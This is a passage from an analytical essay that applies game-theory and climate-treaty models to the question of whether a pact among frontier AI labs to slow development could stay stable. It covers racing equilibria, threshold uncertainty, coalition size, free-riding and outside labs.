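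The trigger strategy also has the weakness that Farrell and Maskin identified, because Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium concept does not rule out both firms agreeing to call off the race.

The other strategy, which produces the "yes" answers on pacing in the table, is more forgiving. A firm that falls behind races until it has caught up. The leader, knowing this, either waits or races a little further before waiting. Once the two are level, both pause until the threshold reaches them. This closely resembles the renegotiation-proof punishment in which the cheater pauses while its victim catches up, and neither firm has to act against its own interest to restore the pact.

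But the leader will wait only if safety is not too far behind. In the example, two equally advanced firms prefer to pause only while the frontier is less than about 0.65 above the threshold. Beyond that point both race, even though the hazard is above 4 per unit of time, so they can expect a disaster within about a quarter of a unit. Pausing would still leave them exposed for 1.3 units before safety caught up, and they would forgo growth throughout. Labs that wait too long to make a pact may therefore lose the incentive to keep it.

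Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard is constant in the middle region and the firms are patient enough, self-interest can also sustain agreements that give both firms more than pacing does. Under these agreements, one firm develops beyond the threshold for a while and the other gets its turn later. The firms would choose this more dangerous arrangement, though the public would presumably prefer that both paced.

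At the other extreme, they show that perpetual racing is the only outcome in any kind of equilibrium if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future heavily enough. The example's discount rate of 3 is too low for this result. They also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds across all equilibria when *g* is above one half and *r* is above α. The bound exists because a firm can pause by itself and get some protection from its rival's fear of disaster, so neither firm will accept an outcome worse than pausing alone.

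### Patience and faster safety work

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress (a higher *g*) discourages racing, although it makes each step forward less dangerous. A higher *g* lowers the risk of racing, but it also shrinks what racing gains over pacing, because firms that pace can move faster too. Under their assumptions, the second effect is at least as large. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.45 would move from the region where pacing is impossible to the one where racing forever is not an equilibrium.

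This result is useful to anyone deciding what to fund, because it means safety research helps even if labs take full commercial advantage of it. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

Patience also helps firms hold back, because in this model a patient firm cares more about the high hazards that come late in a race. In a cartel, patience helps because members care more about future punishment. If the discount rate in the example fell from 3 to 2, the effective hazard would rise from 0.9 to about 1.1, and always racing would stop being an equilibrium. If the hazard were constant above the threshold, patience would make no difference.

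### What the model assumes

The model has two firms and no entry, so no third lab can overtake a pair that has slowed down. Safety improves at a rate the firms don't control, so neither can neglect safety research and rely on its rival's. Both firms know where the threshold is and agree on the hazard beyond it. Neither can win outright, because a lead of a given size always brings the same proportional advantage.

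The last assumption matters a great deal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence and reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that rivals race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". Its players compete to deploy first, and a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser equally, so the loss cancels out when a player compares going first with being beaten, and only the prize affects the choice. The loss does not cancel out in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a leader that slows down lowers the frontier and so reduces the danger it faces. Gan's model lies somewhere between the two, since labs race hard only when they are competing for the prize and each also counts just its own share of the hazard.

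The disagreement is about whether one lab's restraint changes the total risk. It can if the lab has a clear lead, but if several rivals are a few weeks behind, it has almost no effect unless they slow down too.

### A threshold that everyone can see

Barrett's pessimism about treaties came from models in which damage grows smoothly with pollution. But climate negotiators had started to talk about a dangerous threshold, and Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asked whether fear of crossing one would enforce a treaty where nothing else did.

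In his model each unit of emissions that any country cuts brings a small benefit to every country. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country also suffers a large loss *X*. One of his examples has 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, so each must cut 30, at a cost of 450. A country that cuts only the 1 unit it would choose for its own sake saves 449.5 in costs but loses the 29 in benefits it would have gained from cutting the other 29 units. If the other countries each cut 30, it also suffers the loss *X*, because the total falls short of the threshold. It therefore keeps its promise if *X* is at least 420.5.

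The countries would jointly want to avoid the catastrophe if *X* is at least 50. If *X* is between 50 and 420.5, they face the usual prisoner's dilemma. Above 420.5, avoiding the catastrophe is a Nash equilibrium, and the only remaining problem is that failing together is also an equilibrium. A treaty can solve that by specifying what each country should do, and in Barrett's phrase, nature herself enforces the agreement.

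The threshold also makes it less attractive for a country to stay outside a treaty. Barrett takes a game in which six players with €40 each must contribute €120 between them, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. Under a treaty among all six, each contributes €20. If one player withdraws, the other five do best by contributing €84 in total, which leaves the outsider to pay the last €36 or face the 90% risk. Either way, it can expect to keep about €4, compared with €20 if it had stayed in the treaty. The argument assumes that the five can commit to their contributions before the outsider decides. For the argument to apply to labs, the outsider would also have to believe that its own restraint was indispensable to avoiding catastrophe.

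These results no longer hold if nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 500 to 700 units, a country that cuts one unit less raises the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point. Together the countries would still want to eliminate the risk if *X* were above 113, but acting separately they would do so only if *X* were in the thousands. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because countries replace *X* with its expected value.

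### Testing it on 400 students

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this prediction with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips at €0.10 and up to 10 more at €1. Each chip a student bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. The experimenters did not mention climate change.

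They ran ten groups in each of four versions. In the first, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the second, the threshold was the same but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked it after the students had bought their chips. In the fourth, both the loss and the threshold were uncertain.

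| Version | Average group proposal (chips) | Average group purchase (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold and loss | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Uncertain loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Uncertain threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain most of this. With a known threshold of 150, a student who bought 10 chips instead of 15 saved €5 but caused everyone in the group, including themselves, to lose €15. With an uncertain threshold, the group could be sure of avoiding catastrophe only if everyone bought 20. A student who bought 10 instead saved €10, lost €0.50 in shared benefits, and lost another €1.50 on average from the added chance of catastrophe.

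Students also kept their pledges more often when they knew the threshold: 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and each of the two failures happened because one student broke a pledge. When they did not know the threshold, most bought fewer chips than they had pledged (82% in one version and 75% in the other), even though their groups proposed higher targets. Many students told the experimenters that they saw proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Based on proposals alone, the groups that did not know the threshold would have seemed more committed.

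The students bought some chips, although theory predicted they would buy none when the threshold was uncertain. About a third of them bought exactly the 10 cheap chips, which resembles the modest, inexpensive safety measures that labs might take without a pact. That was far too few, and none of the 20 groups reached the threshold.

In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how much uncertainty groups could tolerate by narrowing the range of possible thresholds step by step (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*). *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that 80% of groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was known and 40% did when it lay between 145 and 155, but none did when the range was 140 to 160 or wider.

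Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning partway through the game could help groups that had started out uncertain about the threshold. They had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, and told some groups after the fifth round that the range of possible thresholds had narrowed. Narrowing it to within 10% of the threshold increased cooperation, though not reliably, and narrowing it only to within 30% did not help.

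These experiments leave out the commercial rivalry between labs, which probably makes the real problem harder, since no student earned more when another lost. They also lasted only an hour and had small stakes, and nobody can be sure how executives would behave with their companies or their lives at risk. The result on uncertain thresholds is still persuasive, because it appeared in both the one-round and the ten-round games and follows from simple incentives.

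The labs are in the same position as the students who faced an uncertain threshold, but their range of uncertainty is much wider. No one can say at which capability level a disaster becomes possible. The labs can learn from incidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face that the danger is closer, but they can't use them to locate the threshold to within anything like 10%.

Labs could write a threshold into their pact, for example by agreeing to stop when a model passes a certain test. But unlike with the known threshold, going slightly past a line the labs drew themselves causes no disaster. Labs are deterred from crossing it by how the other labs would react instead, which brings back the compliance problem. Barrett jokes that countries could solve this by building a doomsday machine that set off a catastrophe once pollution reached a specified level.

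Rivals therefore hold back for different reasons in Barrett's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. In Barrett's, countries act once, and they hold back because they know where the threshold for catastrophe lies. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the hazard can rise gradually from zero, and firms hold back because each can see and respond to the other's moves. A safety pact could hold under either condition alone, but it is unlikely to hold if labs can see neither the threshold nor one another's moves.

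### When labs disagree about the danger

In both models, all parties have the same view of the risk, but in September 2026 the people building frontier AI systems described it in different terms.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He described this as his personal view and said that the risk from today's models remained low (Financial Express, *'AI could kill all humans'*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top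 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

Amodei refused to give a number, telling CNN that a single percentage made the risk sound like a roll of the dice, according to the International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. He thought the chance of something going wrong was very low on the right path and possibly higher than Hubinger's figure on the wrong one.

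This is closer to what the theory needs, because a lab deciding whether to pace has to compare the danger if everyone races with the danger if everyone paces. A single estimate such as Hubinger's averages the two, weighted by how likely he thinks a race is. Two researchers who both estimate 10% could disagree completely about whether slowing down would help.

Even if the 10% estimate is right, a 10% risk of catastrophe over a decade is a weaker reason to hold back than it seems. Spread evenly, it is a hazard of about 1% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hazard of that size sustains pacing only if a general race would add no more than about one percentage point a year to each lab's profit growth. If a race would add ten points, the effective hazard would have to be 10% a year, or about 63% over a decade, to sustain pacing.

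This probably understates the motive to hold back. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also counted the harm to society would pace more readily. Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, but many lesser disasters could also put a lab out of business. The risk is also probably concentrated in the years when systems become far more capable, and would then be well above 1% a year. Lab leaders who believe they might die will not think like a profit-maximising firm. But a pact that relies on this belief needs every member's leaders to hold it and to let it decide how fast they go.

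Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the lower cutoff still applies if each firm has its own estimate of the effective hazard. A firm whose estimate is below the cutoff believes it can guarantee itself more by racing than it would get by pacing, so it will not pace permanently, however worried its rival is. Whether the pact holds therefore depends on the lowest estimate among its members, and an industry average or a survey of researchers is weak evidence of that.

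Suppose the cutoffs are again 0.5 and 1, and one lab puts the effective hazard at 1.2 while the other puts it at 0.3. If the worried lab is ahead, it slows down and the other overtakes it. Once behind, it has no reason to stay slow, because in this model only the frontier creates risk. It speeds up again and follows its rival as closely as it can. The two labs would seem equally reckless to an outsider. A lab's speed is therefore poor evidence of what its leaders believe, at least when it is not in the lead.

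Labs that agree on the risk can also act differently because one is ahead of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states, with separate thresholds for how bad a loss of control must be before the front-runner and the laggard would each pause alongside the other. In one case, a front-runner that fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway pauses while the laggard races. In another, a "trust game", both prefer a mutual pause but each fears being the only one to stop. In a third, both race even though they accept that the race will probably end in ruin.

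Labs could reduce their disagreement by pooling evidence, but they have reasons to distrust each other's claims about risk. A lab might exaggerate its fears to persuade rivals to slow down, or play them down to avoid regulation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, students facing an uncertain threshold used their proposals in this way. Rivals learn more from a lab's sacrifices than from its statements, and Anthropic's six-week delay was a stronger signal than any published probability.

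Disagreement about the danger makes one kind of pact easier to sign. If labs promise to pause only after a model fails an agreed test, an optimistic lab will sign because it expects no model to fail and so expects to give up almost nothing. A pessimistic lab will sign because it expects a failure and wants its rivals bound when that happens. If a model does fail, the optimistic lab learns that it underestimated the danger, and the pact will hold if the lab raises its estimate enough to make pausing worthwhile.

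## How many developers can a stable pact include, and how much can it ask?

The models of mutual pacing in the previous section have only two firms, so they leave out free-riding. Economists who study environmental treaties have concentrated on that problem.

### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining it. In both tests, each party assumes that no one else will join or leave. Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors proposed the definition in 1983 for cartels in which some firms jointly set a high price and the rest sell at that price without limiting their own output. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994) used it to model treaties among identical countries (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008, *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*). The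 economics site VoxEU adds a third condition, that members must do better than they would with no agreement.

The treaty models usually have two stages. Each party first decides whether to join. The members then choose the restraint that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. Most of these models assume that members keep the terms, so they apply the participation test but not the compliance test.

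### Why a full-strength pact stops at three

Suppose every party gains 1 from each unit of restraint that anyone exercises, and a party that exercises *q* units loses *q*²/2 by doing so. Its payoff is then the total restraint *Q* minus *q*²/2. For labs, a unit of restraint might be a few weeks' delay to the next model, and the gain would be a lower risk of catastrophe.

A party acting alone chooses 1 unit, because any more would leave it worse off. Each member of a coalition of *k* chooses *k* units, because every unit benefits all *k* members. Outsiders still choose 1 unit.

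Suppose one member leaves. It cuts its own restraint from *k* units to 1, which saves it (*k*² − 1)/2. Total restraint falls by those *k* − 1 units, and by another *k* − 1 because the remaining members each do one unit less when they no longer take the leaver's benefit into account. The leaver therefore loses 2(*k* − 1) in benefits. It gains overall if (*k*² − 1)/2 is larger than 2(*k* − 1), which simplifies to *k* > 3.

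In a pact of three, a member that leaves saves 4 and loses 4, so it has no reason to leave. In a pact of six, a member that leaves saves 17.5 and loses 10, so it gains by leaving. The table compares the results of a three-member pact with the outcome in which nobody cooperates.

| Number of parties | Gain to each party if all cooperate fully | Gain to each of three members | Gain to each outsider | Share of the full gain won by the three-member pact |
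|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | none outside | 100% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 6 | 12.5 | 2 | 6 | 32% |
| 10 | 40.5 | 2 | 6 | 12% |

A three-member pact would achieve two-thirds of the full gain if only the four labs whose leaders endorsed slowing down in September 2026 mattered, and about a third if all six signatories of the White House Accord did. The last row matches, in different units, an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, in which ten countries earn 38,000 in total without a treaty, 57,200 with a three-member treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation.

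Changing the costs and benefits does not change the limit of three parties. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that a higher benefit from restraint makes joining more valuable, but also makes members restrain themselves more, which raises the cost of joining. The two effects cancel out. The limit does depend on the shape of the curves. The FAO reports a version with a different cost curve in which only two parties join, and one with a constant cost per unit in which none do.

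The calculation does not predict which three parties would join. Every party would rather be an outsider and gain 6 than be a member and gain 2. A pact of two is also stable, and so is no pact at all, because a lone member would do the same as it does as an outsider. The discussion accompanying the FAO example suggests that differences between countries help here, since those with the most to gain are the natural first members. Among labs, the most worried might join first.

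### Barrett's two models

Barrett (1994) reached his conclusion with two models. In one, members move first, outsiders respond, and each extra unit of restraint is worth less than the one before. Osmani and Tol (2006), in *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection*, restate this model with an example of ten countries. Without a treaty, each country does 8.6 units of restraint and gets a payoff of 725.5. The stable treaty has five members, who do 9.7 units each, and the outsiders take advantage by cutting back to 7.7. Members end up with 725.8 each and outsiders with 730.0. The treaty achieves about a fifth of the gain from full cooperation, which would have raised total payoffs by less than 2%.

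With other parameters, a stable treaty in this model can include anything from no countries to all of them. But when many countries share the resource, they all join only if the treaty changes little. With so many members, one departure barely affects the rest, so they have little reason to cut back in response, and too small a response won't deter anyone from leaving.

Moving first usually lets a coalition grow larger, because the members can plan for the outsiders' reaction. In the standard case above it makes no difference, since outsiders choose 1 whatever the members do. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, doubts that members could commit themselves to moving first, and sees no good reason why a country that leaves a treaty should lose that advantage. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, find that moving first supports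 large coalitions when abatement is cheap, but that countries would then abate nearly as much without a coalition.

Barrett's other model is a repeated game. With the standard payoffs, a threat to abandon cooperation forever sustains full cooperation among any number of countries if the discount factor is at least 1/2, as the FAO shows. But that threat is not renegotiation-proof. When Barrett requires renegotiation-proof punishments, the number of countries again affects whether full cooperation can be sustained. In one of his examples, at most 67 countries can sustain it. Cutting the cost of restraint by about a third raises the limit to 102 countries, but it also cuts the gains from cooperating by more than half, because countries would restrain themselves more without a treaty.

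Barrett (1998) then showed in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that the limit depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 are few enough for others. A simple version shows why. Suppose each party can choose to restrain itself, which means it gives up *c* and every party, including itself, gains 1. If all *n* parties restrain themselves, each earns *n* − *c*. After a breach, the cheater must restrain itself for one round while everybody else stops. The others earn 1 each in that round but would earn *n* − *c* by forgiving, so they will carry out the punishment only if *n* is no larger than *c* + 1.

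If *c* is 1.5, two parties can sustain cooperation but three cannot. If *c* is 199.5, 200 parties can sustain it, but each gains only 0.5. Under this punishment, no member of a stable pact can gain more than 1, the value of a single party's restraint.

This limit depends on every other member joining in the punishment. Suppose six parties face a cost of 2.5, and the pact names two members who stop restraining themselves for a round after a breach. Each of the two earns 4 in that round and would earn 3.5 by forgiving, so both prefer to punish. The cheater gained 1.5 from the breach and loses 2 in the punishment. All six can then cooperate if they are patient, even though the earlier rule allowed only three. The three bystanders also lose 2 each during the punishment, and in a safety pact this would mean exposing them to extra danger. Still, naming in advance who may respond to a breach is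 an easy way to make a larger pact credible.

Barrett concluded in the same paper that free-riding, rather than compliance, limits international cooperation. Harstad argues that compliance is probably harder to achieve than participation. In the standard case with six parties, a member of a full-strength pact earns 18. A party that openly refuses to join earns 25.5, because the other five cut back from 6 units to 5. A party that joins and secretly does only 1 unit earns 30.5, because the others keep doing 6 until they find out. Barrett's conclusion therefore suits pacts whose members quickly see each other's conduct, which Osmani and Tol list as an assumption of his 1994 model. Harstad's concern would be more relevant if a lab could hide a breach for months.

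### Asking less of more parties

A pact can also keep more members by requiring less of each. If six parties agree to do only a fraction *m* of what would maximise their joint payoff, each does 6*m* units instead of 6. If one leaves, the remaining five do 5*m* each. A party that stays earns 36*m* − 18*m*², and one that leaves earns 25*m* + 0.5, so all six stay as long as *m* is no more than about 0.56. At that limit, each does about 3.4 units, and together they achieve about 72% of the gain from full cooperation, more than twice what a full-strength pact of three achieves. With ten parties, the best modest pact achieves about 48%, compared with 12% for a full-strength pact of three.

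Finus explains why a slightly lower target makes leaving a pact less attractive relative to staying. Members of a full-strength pact already exercise the amount of restraint that is best for them as a group, so they lose almost nothing when the target drops slightly. A free-rider loses noticeably more, because it was benefiting from the members' restraint without restraining itself.

Harstad derives a limit for a slightly different rule, in which members scale down only the restraint that goes beyond what each would do alone. If *w* is the fraction they keep, a pact of *k* members is stable when *k* is no larger than 1 + 2/*w*. Under this rule, each member adds at most 2 units of restraint to its solo choice, however many parties join, so a larger pact only means that more parties do the same modest amount. For six parties, the pact achieves 64% of the full gain.

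Once all six have joined the modest pact, each would earn 18 instead of about 14.5 if they raised the target to full strength, so they would be tempted to agree to do it. But then a member would leave, so the parties have to settle for less than they would jointly choose. Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) relaxes the usual assumption of rationality to allow for this, and finds that countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep". Finus and Maus's *Modesty May Pay!* (2008) likewise finds that modest targets can bring more participation and better results, though never the best possible outcome.

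Negotiators may be able to commit to modest targets through their choice of procedure. Under the Paris Agreement, each country proposes its own contribution and the others review it. In Harstad's model of this process, countries offer somewhat more than they would do alone, to lower the risk that others reject the deal, but less than would be best for them jointly. The Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts centrally, and only 37 countries ended up with commitments, while 195 signed the Paris Agreement, though this compares only two treaties, which differ in many other ways. Frontier labs already write their own safety policies, much as countries propose their own contributions under the Paris Agreement, and a pact built from those policies would probably include many labs but ask little of each. Harstad adds that modest targets stop helping once every party that matters has joined, because a lower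 target then brings in nobody new.

### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

Parties usually comply with shallow treaties, so a good compliance record can be misleading. In the 1990s, some political scientists and international lawyers argued that states mostly comply with treaties without any threat of punishment, and that disputes call for better management instead of enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little change. They compare this to a school orchestra that switches to easier pieces, so it can rehearse less without making more mistakes.

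They also show how quickly the punishment needed to prevent cheating grows with a treaty's depth. In their example, two states each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty and have a discount factor of 0.95. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, a two-period punishment is enough. Even a permanent trade war can sustain a cut of only about 37%. Deeper treaties would fail even though both states would benefit from them.

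The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, seems to be a counterexample because it is both broad and demanding. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* argues that the treaty may have achieved little more than countries would have achieved on their own. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that acting alone would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. The agency put the benefit with the treaty at about $3.6 trillion, so other countries' participation was worth some $2.2 trillion to the United States. The estimate doesn't show how much of that gain came from the treaty, because that depends on what those countries would have done without it.

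Any assessment of a safety pact will face the same difficulty. Perfect compliance with a promise to test models before release, for example, would show little about the pact's effect, because the labs already run such tests. The White House Accord has the same broad and shallow form. A better measure is how much later, or how much more carefully, members release models than they would have without the pact. Nobody observes this difference directly, and labs have a reason to exaggerate it.

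### What else could make a pact larger

Asking less is not the only way past the limit of three. The table compares possible arrangements among six parties, using the payoffs above.

| Arrangement | Restraint per member | Gain to each member | Share of the full gain | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full-strength pact of three | 3 | 2 | 32% | Three parties accept the worse role |
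| Two separate pacts of three | 3 | 8 | 64% | The two groups stay separate |
| All six at 56% strength | 3.4 | 9.0 | 72% | Members do not raise the target |
| Five members at full strength | 5 | 8 | 80% | Each member expects its departure to set off others |
| All six at full strength | 6 | 12.5 | 100% | The others would abandon the pact if one refused |

The last row describes a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only if enough parties ratify it. If the clause requires all six, each party prefers signing and earning 18 to refusing and earning 5.5 without a pact. Osmani and Tol cite work by Carraro and colleagues showing that such clauses can make treaties more successful, and Finus notes that almost all environmental agreements have had one. But if one party refuses anyway, the other five can earn 13.5 each by going ahead without it, compared with 5.5 if they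 give up. They would be tempted to waive the clause, which would let the party that refused earn 25.5. A clause that requires every essential lab to join therefore works only to the extent that the others are willing to abandon a pact that would still benefit them.

Some treaties have used this kind of threat. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom (for Canada) agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. A signatory that suspected a violation could give notice, and if the parties could not agree on a remedy, the whole treaty would end nine months later. The FAO counts the treaty as a success and argues that the threat deterred cheating because everyone would have lost from a return to open hunting. Three regional agreements on locust control would end if membership fell below three, unless the remaining two decided to continue. By contrast, the International Plant Protection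 Convention had 81 members, no minimum membership and weak obligations. These treaties fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because there are few of them and they were chosen for fitting it.

The fourth row of the table comes from Ray and Vohra's version of the model, as described by Harstad, in which members can leave but not return, and each anticipates what others will do next. In the basic model, a member that considers leaving assumes that the rest will stay. In Ray and Vohra's version, a pact of four is unstable because one member gains by leaving and the other three then stay. A pact of five is stable because a member that left would expect the resulting pact of four to shrink to three. It would earn 11.5 outside a pact of three, compared with 13.5 by staying. The stable sizes are 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20. Labs can probably foresee each other's moves this well, but the calculation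 also depends on departures being permanent, and nothing would stop a lab from rejoining.

Economists disagree more broadly about how the others react when one party stays out. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* contrasts the view that only small coalitions are stable, which it attributes to Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco, with Chander and Tulkens' argument for a treaty among all countries. Chander and Tulkens get their optimistic result by assuming that if some countries break away, the rest stop cooperating altogether. Barrett and the others assume that the remaining members continue with a slightly weaker treaty. The second assumption seems more natural for labs that have already invested in a pact, unless they cannot do without the missing lab.

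Labs might also form separate pacts. Osmani and Tol find that two agreements do far better than one when there are few countries and the damage is high. According to VoxEU's account of the research, a second agreement barely helps when there are many countries. In the six-party example, adding a second pact of three doubles the gain. American labs and Chinese labs could therefore each form a stable pact without a single global agreement. The model assumes that each group benefits fully from the other's restraint, which requires at least that each can see what the other is doing.

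Differences between the parties make a larger pact possible only if some parties can pay others. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge study two types of country. When the countries differ only in their abatement costs, no stable treaty has more than three members, however large the difference, and payments between members add little. When they differ in how much damage they suffer, payments can support a much larger treaty, and the greater the difference, the larger the treaty can be. The one or two countries that suffer most pay the others to join. In the six-party example, one party could afford to bring the other five into a full-strength pact only if it valued restraint about nine times as much as each of them. Labs disagree about the danger, but a lab would have to be exceptionally worried, and rich, to pay the others to join.

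In Battaglini and Harstad's 2016 model, countries can agree on emissions but not on how much to invest in green technology. A country that has invested a lot can cut emissions cheaply, so its partners will press it to accept tighter limits in the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest too little when a short agreement is about to expire. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a long agreement avoids it.

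Members of a climate agreement can credibly threaten a country that stays out. If everyone they expect has joined, they sign a long agreement. If one country stays out, they may prefer a short one, so that it can join next time. Under the short agreement they invest less and pollute more, which hurts the country that stayed out and makes free-riding less attractive. How many members this supports depends on the discount factor and on the cost of investing relative to the cost of using less energy. With a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow up to six members at a cost ratio of 1.5 and up to nine at 1.2. If investment is very expensive, the limit falls back to three.

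Safety research could play a similar role in a pact among labs. It is hard to specify in a contract, and a lab that had done a lot of it could meet a strict standard more easily than its rivals, so they might press it to accept one. But the result depends on the order of moves. Harstad cites later work by Eichner and Kollenbach in which a different order removes the hold-up problem, and the stable coalition is small again. A short pact also brings back the risk of a known end date, which can unravel compliance in a prisoner's dilemma.

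### Where labs differ from polluting countries

The labs' biggest advantage over countries negotiating on climate change is that there are fewer of them. With 200 countries, a three-member pact achieves about 0.03% of the full gain under the formula behind the table. With only a few labs, even the pessimistic result allows a useful agreement.

Market rivalry seems to make safety pacts harder to sustain, since an outsider also takes customers from the members. According to Osmani and Tol, Barrett's model assumes that each party's costs are independent of what the others do. That assumption fails for labs, because restraint costs a lab more when its rivals are racing.

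Suppose a party also loses *s* to its rivals for each unit by which its restraint exceeds their average. Without a pact, each party then does 1 − *s* units instead of the standard 1. But the algebra has the same form as before, so the largest stable coalition still has three members. Because members lose customers to an outsider, they reduce their restraint by more than in the standard case when someone leaves. With three parties and *s* = 1, the two that remain drop from 3 units each to 1.5, rather than to 2, and the leaver earns 4.5, the same as if it had stayed.

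That result requires the remaining members to adjust quickly. If they kept to their original 3 units, the leaver would earn 9 instead of 4.5. A polluter in the same position would earn 6.5, so rivalry more than doubles the gain from leaving. A pact that fixed its members' terms for a year would give an outsider that larger reward all year. A pact that let members loosen their limits as soon as a competitor refused to join would be much harder to exploit, but less safe.

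Rivalry does more damage to a pact if lost customers do not come back. In the calculation above, a lab that loses business by restraining itself recovers it once the restraint ends. But a lead in capabilities may last, particularly if better models help to build their successors. The outsider would then keep part of its gain after the pact collapsed, however the other labs responded. This is probably the most serious omission from the treaty models when they are applied to labs.

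Another difference may help the labs. In the treaty models, restraint adds up, so five countries' cuts are worth something even if the sixth does nothing. That fits AI if each racing lab adds its own chance of disaster, as in the payoff table at the start. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the most capable lab. If that model had six labs instead of two, one lab racing at the frontier would make the other five's restraint useless, and they would have no reason to continue it.

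A lab that refused to join would then end the pact for everyone, including itself. It would therefore sign if it preferred mutual pacing to a general race and trusted the others to pace. The danger would act as a minimum-participation clause that the other members could not waive. All six labs could belong to a stable, deep pact, but one capable lab that did not share their fear of a race would prevent it.

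## What do outsiders and new entrants do to a pact?

Amodei's plan for slowing down would leave some capable rivals outside the pact from the start, and new ones could appear later. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then work with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

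### What it takes for a lab to slow down

Gan models several labs in a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on capability research, and a higher share gets it to the end sooner. One lab then wins a commercial prize Π, and every lab also has a value *B* that doesn't depend on winning. Slower research lowers the danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff.

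In this model a lab accepts one more month of delay only if the value of a month is more than

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

The value of a month is how much total hazard over the takeoff period would fall if every lab took a month longer.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main case |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of labs | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate, the cost of receiving the payoff a month later | 0.25% a month |
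| κ | How strongly a head start affects who wins the prize (each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ) | 0.075 a month |
| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*) | 0.50 |

A month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by *r* because the payoff arrives later. When the labs are level, the delay also lowers it by κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.5%, because the lab loses some of its chance at the prize. The total loss is 2.75%. The lab gets only a third of the safety benefit, because its own models cause only a third of the danger, so the full benefit has to be at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for the delay to be worthwhile.

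The threshold for a common rule that slows every lab equally is only *r*, or 0.25%, because one of the labs wins the prize at any agreed speed and the labs together receive the whole safety benefit.

With these numbers, three racing labs each put 50% of their compute into research and finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them jointly, they put only 0.06% into research, which is close to a halt. They then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If the rule may delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the best rule has them put 7.7% into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

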